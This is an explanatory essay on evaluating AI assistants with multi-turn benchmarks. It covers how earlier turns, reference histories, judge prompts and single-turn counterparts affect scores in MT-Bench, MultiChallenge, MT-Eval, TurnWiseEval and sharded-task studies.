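# Evaluating AI assistants on multi-turn conversations: how earlier turns change difficulty and what benchmarks should control

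## What a multi-turn test item contains

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) trained to answer users' messages. Researchers compare assistants with benchmarks, which are collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In most older benchmarks, each item was a single question with a single scored answer. But people tend to ask an assistant something, read the answer, object to part of it, mention something they had left out and ask again. A multi-turn benchmark tests an assistant in the middle of such a conversation. Each item consists of an earlier exchange and a new request, and the assistant is scored on its reply to that request.

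The earlier turns change how hard the new request is. They may contain a fact that the request leaves out, a wrong version of that fact, or the right fact among pages of other conversation. The same model can therefore score differently on the same request in two benchmarks, even if neither benchmark contains an error.

### The transcript as input

A chat model retains nothing of the conversation between messages. Each time the user writes, the surrounding software sends the model the transcript again, and the model produces its next reply from that text. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, the interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't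 have to resend it, but the model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for it as input.

The assistant's earlier replies become part of its input. If it writes a wrong figure in its first reply, that figure is still in the transcript when the user asks the next question. The assistant doesn't have to have written those replies. Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and a benchmark author can likewise write both sides of a conversation and have any model continue it.

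A test item does not perfectly match a real conversation. If the model wrote an earlier reply itself, a record of its reasoning can be sent back to it with the next request, but a reply by another author has no such record. Products also trim transcripts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that summarise early turns once a conversation reaches the model's length limit.

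Some notation helps from here on. Write U1 for the user's first message, A1 for the assistant's reply to it, and so on up to Ut, the request under test. A turn is one message from either side, although some authors count a message and its reply together as one turn. Everything before Ut, that is U1, A1, …, U(t−1), A(t−1), is the history. The model receives the history and Ut and writes At. For a given request, the score on At has the form

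Q(model | history)

where Q stands for quality and the bar means "given", as it does in probability. The natural comparison is with the single-turn counterpart: the same request, with all the information it needs, in one message with nothing before it. The gap between the two scores is the effect of the history on that model.

### Who writes the conversation, and which replies count

A history whose assistant replies come from the model under test is its own history. If a person or another model wrote them, it is a borrowed history. Suppose models M and N each hold their own conversation, with histories hM and hN. The difference between their scores then splits into two parts:

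Q(M | hM) − Q(N | hN) = [Q(M | hM) − Q(N | hM)] + [Q(N | hM) − Q(N | hN)]

The term Q(N | hM), the score N would get by continuing M's conversation, appears in both brackets with opposite signs and cancels out. The first bracket compares the two models on M's conversation. The second is what N would gain or lose by continuing from M's earlier replies instead of its own. A benchmark that runs each model on its own history reports only the sum of the two. That sum may be what a prospective user wants, since a model that spoils its own conversations is a worse assistant, but it is much less useful for finding out why N scored lower.

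Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate the 1,388 conversations in *MT-Bench-101*, and human annotators screened them. Every model continues from the approved answers rather than from its own earlier replies. These answers form what the field calls a gold history, here called a reference history. They chose this design because the conversations run more smoothly and every model faces the same ones. They also saw a risk that a model could raise its score by picking up the pattern of the good answers earlier in the conversation. Partly for that reason, they score every reply from 1 to 10 and use the lowest score for the whole conversation.

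Someone or something must also write the user's messages. With a fixed history, all the messages are written before the test, and every model gets them unchanged. They can come from recorded conversations with real users, but the essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains that a record cannot show how the user would have responded if the assistant had asked a question instead of answering. To find out, the tester needs a live conversation, in which the user's messages respond to what the tested model writes. Usually a second language model, called the user simulator, plays the user. Its instructions typically contain a persona, facts about the task that the assistant does not have, and advice to be vague at the start.

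*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) describes such a test as a loop. The user simulator sends a message, the car's assistant replies, and an evaluator checks the reply against a list of goals for the conversation. The program adds both messages to the history, and the simulator writes its next message from that history and the goals still open. The loop stops at a maximum number of rounds, or once no goals are open and at least half of those rounds are done. Because the simulator reacts to each reply, two assistants may receive different second messages.

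*ComplexIF* (2026) uses an intermediate arrangement. It prompts one model to draft the user's messages in advance and then rewrite each draft to fit what the assistant actually said, keeping every requirement word for word.

A test item also specifies which replies to score. *ComplexIF* scores only the last one, so it cannot check, for example, whether the assistant kept to a rule throughout the conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of whether models keep following a user's constraints, scores every reply and reports accuracy turn by turn. Scoring every reply shows where a conversation goes wrong, but one early error may lower a model's score several times if later replies build on it.

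### One request with different histories

How much the history matters depends on what the request leaves out. Some requests need nothing from earlier turns; Huang and colleagues put 36.4% of the user turns in their sample of real conversations in this group. Other requests need an earlier user message. In one of their examples, a user pastes in a reading passage and later asks about its influences, which the model can answer from the passage without any of its own replies. Still others need an earlier assistant reply. For example, a user who had asked for references wrote back that "the second one" was not working, and the model needs its earlier list to identify that reference.

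The wording of a request does not always show that it depends on earlier turns. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to keep. The request looks complete on its own, but lilies are poisonous to cats, so a model that overlooks the earlier remark can give a fluent but useless answer.

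An invented example shows how much the history alone can change an item's difficulty. In every version, the last message is "And what is it with 25% tax?", where "it" refers to a desk lamp whose true price before tax is 80, so the correct total is 80 × 1.25 = 100.

| Version | What comes before the request | Reply that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn counterpart | Nothing; the message itself names the lamp and its price of 80 | 100 |
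| Price from the user | The user has said that the lamp costs 80 | 100 |
| Correct price from the assistant | The assistant has given the price as 80 | 100 |
| Wrong price from the assistant | The assistant has given the price as 90 | 100 or 112.50, depending on the scoring rule |
| Buried price | The price of 80, then many unrelated turns | 100 |
| Missing price | Talk about the lamp, but no price | A question about the price |

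Whether the price appears in a user message or correctly in an assistant reply, the model has to work out what "it" refers to, find the 80 and do one multiplication. The two versions can differ in difficulty when the history contains the model's own replies. If the user had written that the lamp was listed at 120 with 40 off and asked for the price, a model that answered 80 would get an easy follow-up, while one that answered 90 would get a harder one because only it would have to deal with a wrong price.

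In that case, 112.50 is the correct result of 90 × 1.25 but the wrong price for the lamp. Whether to count it as right depends largely on what else is in the transcript. If the list price and the discount are there, the model can recompute the 80 and can reasonably be expected to. If the transcript includes no source for the 90 and nothing that contradicts it, a model could arrive at 100 only by luck, and marking 112.50 wrong would only add noise.

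An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies, does not remove the problem. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a paper on scoring multi-turn dialogue, includes two prompts for such a judge. One shows it only the latest user message and the reply, which is not enough to tell whether a bare number correctly answers "And what is it with 25% tax?" The other includes the conversation so far and tells the judge to give top marks to a reply that is both consistent with the conversation and factually sound. These criteria conflict in the lamp example, because the total consistent with the conversation is 112.50 but the correct total is 100. The most helpful reply would probably point out the earlier error, correct the price to 80 and give 100 as the total. The item's writer has to decide beforehand whether to require that reply or only allow it.

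For the buried version, the main task is to make sure the added turns are irrelevant. Ye and colleagues first settle the correct answer and the scoring criteria, then insert from 5 to more than 40 unrelated turns and check that none of them changes or gives away the answer. In one of their items the user is a seventh-grade student, so they reject any inserted turn that would suggest an adult. In the lamp example, a chat about dinner plans would pass, but a chat about a chair costing 60 would not, because "it" might then mean the chair and the item would become a test of resolving references.

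Without the price, the request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed for a correct answer. The model should respond with a request for the price, or at least give the total as 1.25 times the price. In a fixed item the conversation ends there, so the scoring rules must give credit for such a reply. In a live conversation, the user can answer "80" and the model can still reach 100.

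### MT-Bench and MultiChallenge

Two well-known benchmarks handle the conversation history in opposite ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the older one, MT-Bench, which has 80 pairs of questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. The model answers the first question, then receives the second with its own first answer still in the conversation. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10, and a model's result was the average of its 160 scores.

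Half of that average, then, comes from questions with no history and half from questions whose history differs from model to model. One sample item asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Each model rewrites its own post, so a model that wrote a short one has less to do. The effect is clearer in a mathematics item. Its first question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Its second asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. A model that got the first question right already has the answer, x = 2, in its transcript. This is the only real solution, because f(x) = (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7) and the quadratic has no real roots. A model that made an arithmetic mistake in the first question has to solve a cubic, so the second score partly counts the first one again.

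MT-Bench stopped separating the best models some time ago, and near-perfect scores on it were one motive for MultiChallenge. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, all at the data company Scale AI, released 273 conversations in January 2025. Each runs to at most ten turns by their count, with an average of five, and ends with a user message. Every model continues the same conversation, and only that final reply earns a score. There are four categories:

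- Instruction retention (69 conversations). The user sets a rule in the first message and the last reply must still obey it. An organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
- Inference memory (113). The last request silently depends on something the user mentioned earlier. A user looking for a restaurant says that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, then asks for dessert recipes to make for her.
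- Reliable versioned editing (41). The user has had a text or schedule revised several times and refers back to a particular version.
- Self-coherence (50). The user says something that contradicts an earlier assistant reply, and the model should not simply agree. The assistant has explained that one registers an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi; the user, now connected, suggests that only choosing a book remains.

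In each of these histories, one of six leading models, chosen at random, played the assistant. Other language models planned the conversation and played the user, trying to provoke a failure, and human annotators then edited the result. For scoring, an annotator wrote one yes-or-no question per item, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, and a judge model answers it from the final reply alone. That judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, compared with about 37% for a judge given the whole conversation and general criteria.

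Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of the six models failed it. If the models repeated those results in the final test, their average score could not exceed 50%. They averaged about 23%, well below that ceiling, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. The low scores of 2025 therefore reflect real difficulty as well as selection, though Sirdeshmukh and colleagues warn that the selection biases the benchmark against those six models. The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so an editing item counts nearly three times as much as an inference-memory item.

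Scores have since roughly doubled. On Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol now has the highest *MultiChallenge* score, 81.95 ± 4.16, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70 ± 5.30 and Meta's Muse Spark with 75.52 ± 4.05. Scale Labs ranks one model above another only when their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. These three intervals overlap, so none of the models ranks above the others. The scores are also not strictly comparable with the 41.4% of 2025, because Scale AI changed the judge and revised 54 of the tasks in early 2026.

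*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, 2026) found the largest gains in inference memory and instruction retention, while self-coherence and versioned editing remained hard. The first two depend on what the user said earlier, while the last two depend on earlier assistant replies, which the tested model usually did not write in this benchmark. Editing may be the harder skill, or continuing someone else's drafts may add to the difficulty, but the category scores cannot separate these effects.

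## The same request with and without earlier turns

A model that scores badly on a multi-turn item may have trouble with the conversation or with the task itself. If it can't solve a cubic equation, it will also fail to solve one at the end of a long chat, and that failure is no evidence about how it handles chats. Subtracting the multi-turn score from the score on the same request without the earlier turns separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task.

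*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 models the same requests with and without earlier turns and scored the replies out of 10. Llama-2-chat-13B had the largest drop, 2.08 points, from a single-turn average of 7.55 to a multi-turn average of 5.47. ChatGLM3-6B had the lowest multi-turn average, 4.52, but its single-turn average was only 5.71, a drop of 1.19. Adding earlier turns can also reverse the order of two models. Llama-2-chat-7B scored higher than Vicuna-7B without them, 7.21 to 6.31, but lower with them, 5.31 to 5.82.

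Subtracting the score with earlier turns from the score without them is a little crude, since a score already near the bottom of the scale has less room to fall. The difference is still far more informative than the multi-turn score alone.

### How MT-Eval pairs its requests

MT-Eval has 168 dialogues with 1,170 turns in total, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. Kwan and colleagues identified four kinds of interaction from real conversations with assistants.

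| Interaction | Dialogues | Turns | What the user does | Single-turn counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | 38 | 380 | Sets a rule or a list of labels at the start, then sends requests to which it applies | The rule or labels together with the request |
| Expansion | 10 | 70 | Supplies a document, then sets seven different tasks on it | The document together with the task |
| Refinement | 40 | 480 | Supplies a document and an instruction, then keeps adding constraints | The document with one instruction that GPT-4 condensed from the series |
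| Follow-up | 80 | 240 | Asks about the assistant's previous reply | None in the main comparison |

One can also split a complete instruction over several turns, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does to compare full and sharded versions.

All 11 models had lower average scores with the earlier turns than without them. GPT-4 lost least, falling from 9.17 to 8.84. The averages weight the three tasks equally, so Expansion's 70 turns count as much as Refinement's 480. Most of Llama-2-chat-13B's drop came from Recollection, where its score fell from 7.51 to 3.66. It fell from 7.86 to 6.37 in Expansion and from 7.29 to 6.37 in Refinement. A typical Recollection rule tells the assistant to write without commas. GPT-4 followed that rule for all ten turns, while the four other models that Kwan and colleagues examined closely did not follow it in any turn.

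Follow-up questions had no single-turn counterpart because their meaning depends on the previous reply, and each model writes its own. In one dialogue about a healthy man who visits a hospital every day, the user asks whether several signs "from the list you provided" make daily therapy likely. The question makes little sense without the list, and each model has produced a different one.

In an appendix, Kwan and colleagues tried to build these counterparts anyway. They had GPT-4 condense each conversation into one question, but it often left out crucial information, so the researchers reviewed all 240 questions and corrected them where necessary. This time every model did better with the history than without it. GPT-4 scored 9.60 with the history and 9.24 without it, while ChatGLM3-6B scored 8.39 with it and 7.60 without it.

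That result is consistent with the drops in the other tasks. The condensed questions are harder because they contain the facts of the conversation but not the reasoning in the earlier replies. One of them is about David, who has three sisters with one brother each. Asked in condensed form to explain how many brothers David has, Qwen-chat-7B multiplied three by one and answered three. In the conversation, the user had objected to an earlier answer and the model had worked out that David himself is the one brother, so it only had to repeat the explanation. It still got a variant of the puzzle wrong afterward. A condensed question with all the facts can therefore still be a different task if the conversation contains a partial solution.

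### Distance, errors and worked examples

To find out why scores fell, Kwan and colleagues read 200 replies from five of the better models, choosing the replies with the largest score gaps between the two settings. In 99, the model had disregarded an earlier instruction, and in 96 it had built on an earlier error. The remaining five were scoring mistakes. Because these were the worst cases, the proportions may not hold for typical replies. Both causes can still be tested by changing the earlier turns.

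For the first, they inserted unrelated exchanges from real chats into the Refinement dialogues, either before the document or between the document and the instructions. Both placements lengthen the conversation by the same amount, but only the second moves the document away from the request. Qwen-chat-14B scored 6.30 with no inserted exchanges, 6.18 with six before the document, and 5.17 with six between the document and the instructions. Mistral-Instruct-7B scored 6.53, 6.83 and 6.08 in the same conditions. For these two models, distance lowered scores more than length did. Vicuna-13B fell from 6.62 to 5.89 with the exchanges before the document and to 5.56 with them in between, so the extra length alone caused most of its drop. GPT-4's score barely changed in either case.

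To test the second cause, they replaced each model's own replies in the history with reference replies, which were written by GPT-4 and checked by people. The effect was large where later requests build on earlier replies or repeat the same rule. On the Recollection rules, Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B scored 6.93 without history, 3.21 with its own replies, and 7.11 with the reference replies. Vicuna-13B rose from 4.64 with its own replies to 7.32 with the reference replies, also above its score of 6.46 without history. In Refinement, four of the five models gained between 0.4 and 0.84 points. In Expansion, where every request is a separate task on the same document, the reference replies added at most 0.17.

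Whether earlier turns appear to hurt a model's performance can depend on who wrote the assistant's replies in them. A benchmark that used only the reference replies as history would have shown Vicuna-13B following a standing rule better in conversation than in a single message. GPT-4 gained almost nothing when the reference replies replaced its own, which Kwan and colleagues attribute to its making fewer errors. Another, simpler reason is that GPT-4 also wrote the reference replies, so its history hardly changed.

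The reference replies remove errors, but they also show the model what a good answer looks like. Kwan and colleagues tested this second effect by having the model sort documents into 13 categories, such as sports, medicine and food. Four or nine labeled documents came before the one to be classified. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No history | Correct labels, any category | Correct labels, varied, never the current answer | Correct labels, all from one wrong category | Random labels |
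|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 89 |
| Vicuna-13B | 75 | 81 | 84 | 70 | 45 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 94 | 94 | 95 | 86 | 69 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 94 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B | 88 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 57 |

("Wrong" here means wrong for the current document; the labels are correct for the earlier documents.) Varied examples clearly helped Vicuna, Mixtral and GPT-4, even when no example had the label that the current document needed. The models can't have copied the answer in that case, so they must have picked up something about the task, perhaps just the format and the list of possible labels. One-sided examples pulled Vicuna and Qwen below their single-turn scores, although every label in the history was correct, but the other three models did not have this problem. Random labels hurt every model, and adding more of them hurt more. Vicuna was right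 62% of the time after four random labels and 28% after nine.

Even a conversation history with no mistakes can make an item easier or harder, depending on how varied its examples are, which complicates benchmark design.

### TurnWiseEval

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2026) constructs the counterpart differently. Its benchmark, TurnWiseEval, starts from AlpacaEval, an established set of 805 single-turn requests on which a judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed opponent. TurnWiseEval puts up to seven related exchanges before each request. For example, a user asks about memorable plays in sports history before asking for a description of the winning play in a championship game. Every user message is self-contained. GPT-4 (1106-preview) wrote the replies in between, so all models continue from the same history.

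The single-turn counterpart then needs no rewriting, because deleting the history leaves the original AlpacaEval request word for word. But TurnWiseEval covers only conversations in which the model doesn't need the earlier turns. Huang and colleagues classify about a third of real user turns as independent of earlier ones. TurnWiseEval therefore doesn't test for the forgotten rules and misread paragraphs seen in MT-Eval.

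Graf and colleagues use two win rates, both judged by GPT-4.1. TurnWiseEval-Absolute is the share of requests on which the model's reply with history beats GPT-4's reply without history. AlpacaEval uses the same opponent and judge but gives the tested model no history either, so the difference between the two scores shows the effect of the history. TurnWiseEval-Self compares the model's reply with history to its own reply without history. A score of 50 means that the two replies win equally often, and a score below 50 means that the reply without history wins more often.

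| Model | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Difference | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | −5.4 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | −7.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | −0.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | −1.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | +2.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | −1.4 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | −0.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | +0.2 | 41.1 |
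| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | −5.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | −1.3 | 47.6 |

The two measures agree for GPT-5 Chat. It loses five points against GPT-4 when the conversation comes first, and the judge prefers its single-turn replies about 60% of the time. Nine of the ten models score below 50 on Self. But the measures don't always agree. The two Llama models have similar Self scores, yet one gains against GPT-4 when the conversation comes first and the other loses. Qwen 3 8B loses slightly on one measure and wins on the other.

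### How one model can gain and lose at once

Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 is 2.4 points higher with history than without, yet the judge usually prefers its replies without history. Both can be true. Suppose the model wins 16 of 100 requests against GPT-4 in the single-turn setting. With history, its reply gets slightly worse on 60 requests and slightly better on 40. If GPT-4 was already winning all 60, the worse replies don't lower the model's Absolute score. If two of the 40 better replies turn a loss into a win, that score rises from 16 to 18, while its Self score is 40. Most changes in a weak model's quality happen far below GPT-4's level, so they don't affect its win rate against GPT-4.

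The measures also treat length differently. Judges tend to prefer longer replies, so AlpacaEval has a correction, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, derived from a regression of the form

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long. Absolute includes this correction but Self does not, which may matter a good deal. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 to be concise, its replies beat its own standard ones only 22.9% of the time, or 41.9% after the correction. A model that wrote shorter replies later in a conversation could score around 40 on Self for that reason alone. In the sports conversation, for example, the earlier reply is a single paragraph, and a model might well match its length. Graf and colleagues publish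 no reply lengths, so we can't tell how often this happened.

A third possibility is that the judge is inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked on AlpacaEval for cases in which a judge prefers reply A to B and B to C, but C to A. This happened in 4% to 8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and in over 20% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo, it was most common when the three models were of similar quality. A model's two replies to one request are presumably very similar, so the judge could be inconsistent here too. But Xu and colleagues found no such cycles once they averaged over all requests with both reply orders, so I expect inconsistency to explain little of the gap.

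Chance is a more likely explanation for the 2.4-point gain on Absolute. Graf and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, and AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI lists standard errors of up to 1.8 points for a single win rate. For two rates near 17% on 805 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points if one treats them as independent, so a gain of 2.4 is unremarkable. The Self score of 40.2, however, is almost six standard errors below 50, so the preference for the single-turn replies is real, whatever its cause.

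### What the judge gets to read

Graf and colleagues infer from a Self score below 50 that the model performs worse in conversation. That inference depends on what the judge reads. They use AlpacaEval's judging prompt, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes as taking one instruction and two candidate replies, so it has no place for earlier messages. In the test set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the "instruction" field holds only the final request, and the earlier messages are in a separate field. Unless the evaluation code merges the two fields, the judge compares the replies without seeing the earlier messages.

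Many of the earlier questions nearly duplicate the final one. One user asks for the scientific explanation of the northern lights and later asks what causes them. Another asks what Larry Page is known for, then who he is. A sensible assistant might refer back to its earlier answer and add what was missing. A judge who can't see the history will probably prefer a full standalone explanation, because the reply that refers back looks incomplete beside it.

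Other benchmarks do show the judge the conversation. The prompt in *WildBench* (2024) includes the history in a separate slot, with an instruction to read it carefully. Showing the history in TurnWiseEval would create the opposite problem, because the standalone reply would look repetitive. Reporting the near-duplicates separately would be cleaner. If Self rose to about 50 on the remaining requests, the deficit would mostly be a scoring artefact.

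MT-Eval has a milder version of the same gap. Its judge received the document and the user's constraints but not the earlier replies, even when a constraint required the model to reuse words from its "previous response".

A model can get a high Self score without being good at conversation. Because the final requests are self-contained, a model that ignored the earlier turns completely would score about 50, higher than nine of the ten models in the table. Qwen 3 8B's score of 53.2 shows only that, according to the judge, the earlier turns didn't make its replies worse.

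### Weaker replies and more training

GPT-4 wrote the replies in TurnWiseEval's histories, and good replies might serve as worked examples, as they did in MT-Eval. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. No score changed by more than two points. The six versions ranked in the same order on Absolute, and on Self only the top two swapped places, with 0.3 points between them.

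This result fits MT-Eval's Expansion task, where better replies also made little difference because the requests did not build on them. It is weaker evidence about models in general. All six versions share the same origin, so the test can't show whether unrelated models would change rank if the earlier replies came from another author.

The six versions differ in their training. To build the training conversations, called TurnWiseData, Graf and colleagues take an existing request, have GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of it or related questions, and place these before the original. Because GPT-4.1 writes each user message independently, the method needs no user simulator. Fine-tuning Olmo on 10,000 such conversations, with replies for it to imitate, raised its Self score from 30.1 to 42.9 and its Absolute score from 10.0 to 24.1. It also lowered Olmo's scores on a test of instruction following from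 81.3 to 76.7 and on a test of knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. Preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, raised the Self score from 35.0 to as much as 44.2 and barely changed the scores on those two tests.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether these gains show that the models had lacked practice in conversation. Graf and colleagues cut each conversation in a mixed training set of 10,000 down to its first exchange, leaving ordinary single-turn data. Fine-tuning on this data raised Self from 30.1 to 40.2, while fine-tuning on the full conversations raised it to 41.9, so most of the improvement on Self came from more or better chat data of any kind. The longer conversations helped more on Absolute, where the cut version reached 16.9 and the full version 20.7.

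In preference tuning, the single-exchange data moved the two measures in opposite directions. Self improved from 35.0 to 38.9, which on its own would suggest that the gap had narrowed. But the difference between Absolute and AlpacaEval more than doubled, from −5.4 to −11.5, because the model got much better at single-turn requests and hardly better at the same requests after a conversation.

### Counterparts with a definite answer

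Much of this ambiguity comes from asking a judge which of two good replies it prefers. Questions with a definite answer avoid this problem. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ReTurn, a benchmark of such questions. It has 7,000 tasks about video and sound clips, each with a single-turn counterpart that supplies the question and the right clip directly. Across 13 models, median accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 93.7% without history to 72.3% with each model's own history.

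ReTurn also varies the history while keeping the question, the relevant clip and the answer the same. In one pair of conditions, the user asks a question about one clip and later wants it answered for a new one. In the longer conversations, median accuracy was 79.5% when the old clip supported the same answer as the new one and 48.5% when it supported a different answer. In the other pair, the user asks about an earlier clip while a new one is shown. Accuracy was 78.9% when the new clip did little to suggest a different answer and 19.9% when it suggested a plausible wrong one.

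Conversation history did not always lower accuracy. In short, easier conversations, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answered 94.4% of questions about an earlier clip correctly, 1.4 points more than with direct input. Sun and colleagues favoured questions that models could answer directly and on which history had a measurable effect, so the overall drop of about 20 points partly reflects how they built the benchmark. That selection is a weaker explanation for the differences within each pair, where only the competing clip changes.

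## One task spread over several turns

Single-turn benchmarks already contain thousands of tasks with definite answers, and a tester can turn one into a conversation by splitting its instruction into pieces that a user reveals one message at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) called this sharding in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They tested 15 models on the same tasks whole and in pieces, and the models scored 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. A revised version with the same title (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and named an Outstanding Paper (ICLR, 2026).

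### Cutting up an instruction

One of the tasks comes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. The sharded version spreads the same information over five messages:

| Shard | User's message | Answer that the messages so far support |
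|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" | None |
| 2 | "He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister." | None |
| 3 | "He can make 20 snowballs per hour." | None, since the target is missing |
| 4 | "He's trying to get to 60 total." | 60 / 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | "The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes." | 60 / 12 = 5 hours |

After the fourth message the problem looks complete, and 3 hours is a sensible answer. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, so a model that has already given it must redo the calculation.

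To produce such versions, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o split each instruction into its smallest pieces of information and rewrite each piece as a chat message, or shard. The first shard states the general aim, and the others can come in any order. They discarded instructions with fewer than three pieces. They then ran each instruction ten times whole and ten times as a list of shards in a single message, and dropped the instruction if the list scored below 80% of the original's score. They applied the same check to a shuffled list. Finally, they reviewed and edited every instruction by hand. None of the automatic checks used scores from conversations, so these checks, unlike MultiChallenge's selection process, did not favor items that models fail in conversation.

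### The simulated conversation

Four of the six kinds of task use a live conversation, which runs as a loop:

1. The user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, sends the first shard, and the model under test replies.
2. GPT-4o-mini, with a different prompt, sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a general discussion or an attempt at an answer.
3. If the reply is an attempt, GPT-4o-mini copies out the answer itself, for example a number or a block of code, and the original benchmark's scoring program checks it.
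4. If the answer is correct, the conversation ends. Otherwise the simulator picks the remaining shard that best fits the conversation, rewords it and sends it. The conversation also ends when no shards remain.

A conversation's score is that of its best attempt. In the other two kinds of task, the shards come without a simulator, and the model must give an updated answer each time.

The simulator's prompt describes a lazy user in a hurry, who reveals at most one shard per message and never asks a question. If the model asks about something no shard covers, the user says something like "I don't know". The model under test gets no advance notice that the information will arrive in pieces. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of these conversations by hand and judged 97.8% of them valid, so errors in the simulation or answer extraction can explain only a small part of the drop.

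One conversation, published in full, shows how a model can fail. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates their calories instead of asking which pastries the user means. Over the next five messages, the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450, and each mini version has a third as many. The model correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls in its fifth reply and 45,000 for the muffins in its sixth, but it never adds them. The extracted answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000, and the conversation scores zero.

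### Five ways to deliver the same information

A model may score low on a sharded task because the task is hard, because it is spread over a conversation, or because the rewording lost information. Laban and colleagues used five conditions to separate these causes.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | That the task itself is too hard |
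| Concat | All the shards as a list in one message | That sharding lost information or made the wording harder |
| Sharded | One shard per message | (The condition under test) |
| Recap | A Sharded conversation, then a message that repeats everything | That the model fails only because the user's information is scattered |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, with all earlier ones repeated | The same, with reminders at every turn |

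Concat is the most important control, but it differs from Sharded in more than the number of messages. In Sharded, the simulator rewords each shard again before sending it, while Concat uses the shards as written. Concat also begins with an instruction to complete the task using every point on the list. A Sharded conversation never includes such a request, and its last message is often just one more detail. Llama's last message was about muffins, so its final reply about them was a fairly natural response.

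Recap does include the request. Its last message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists everything the user has said and asks it to try again. Laban and colleagues ran Recap and Snowball with two models on the four pass/fail tasks:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

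Recap closed about half of the gap between Sharded and Full for GPT-4o, and Snowball closed 18% of it. For GPT-4o-mini, Recap closed 44% of the gap and Snowball closed 31%.

The Recap result is more telling because its last message contains everything that a Concat message does. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of its Sharded conversations but only 9.1% of the time in Concat. Even if every Concat failure fell on a task that it also failed in conversation, a fresh Concat message would have solved at least (40.9 − 9.1) / 40.9, or 78%, of the failed cases. Recap solved 43% of them, assuming that conversations already solved still counted as solved. Scattered information therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the transcript, which includes the model's own wrong answers, seems to have also hurt its last attempt. Recap can't separate the effect of those answers from that of the other earlier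 messages, so doing that requires the replay experiments in the next section.

### The 39% drop

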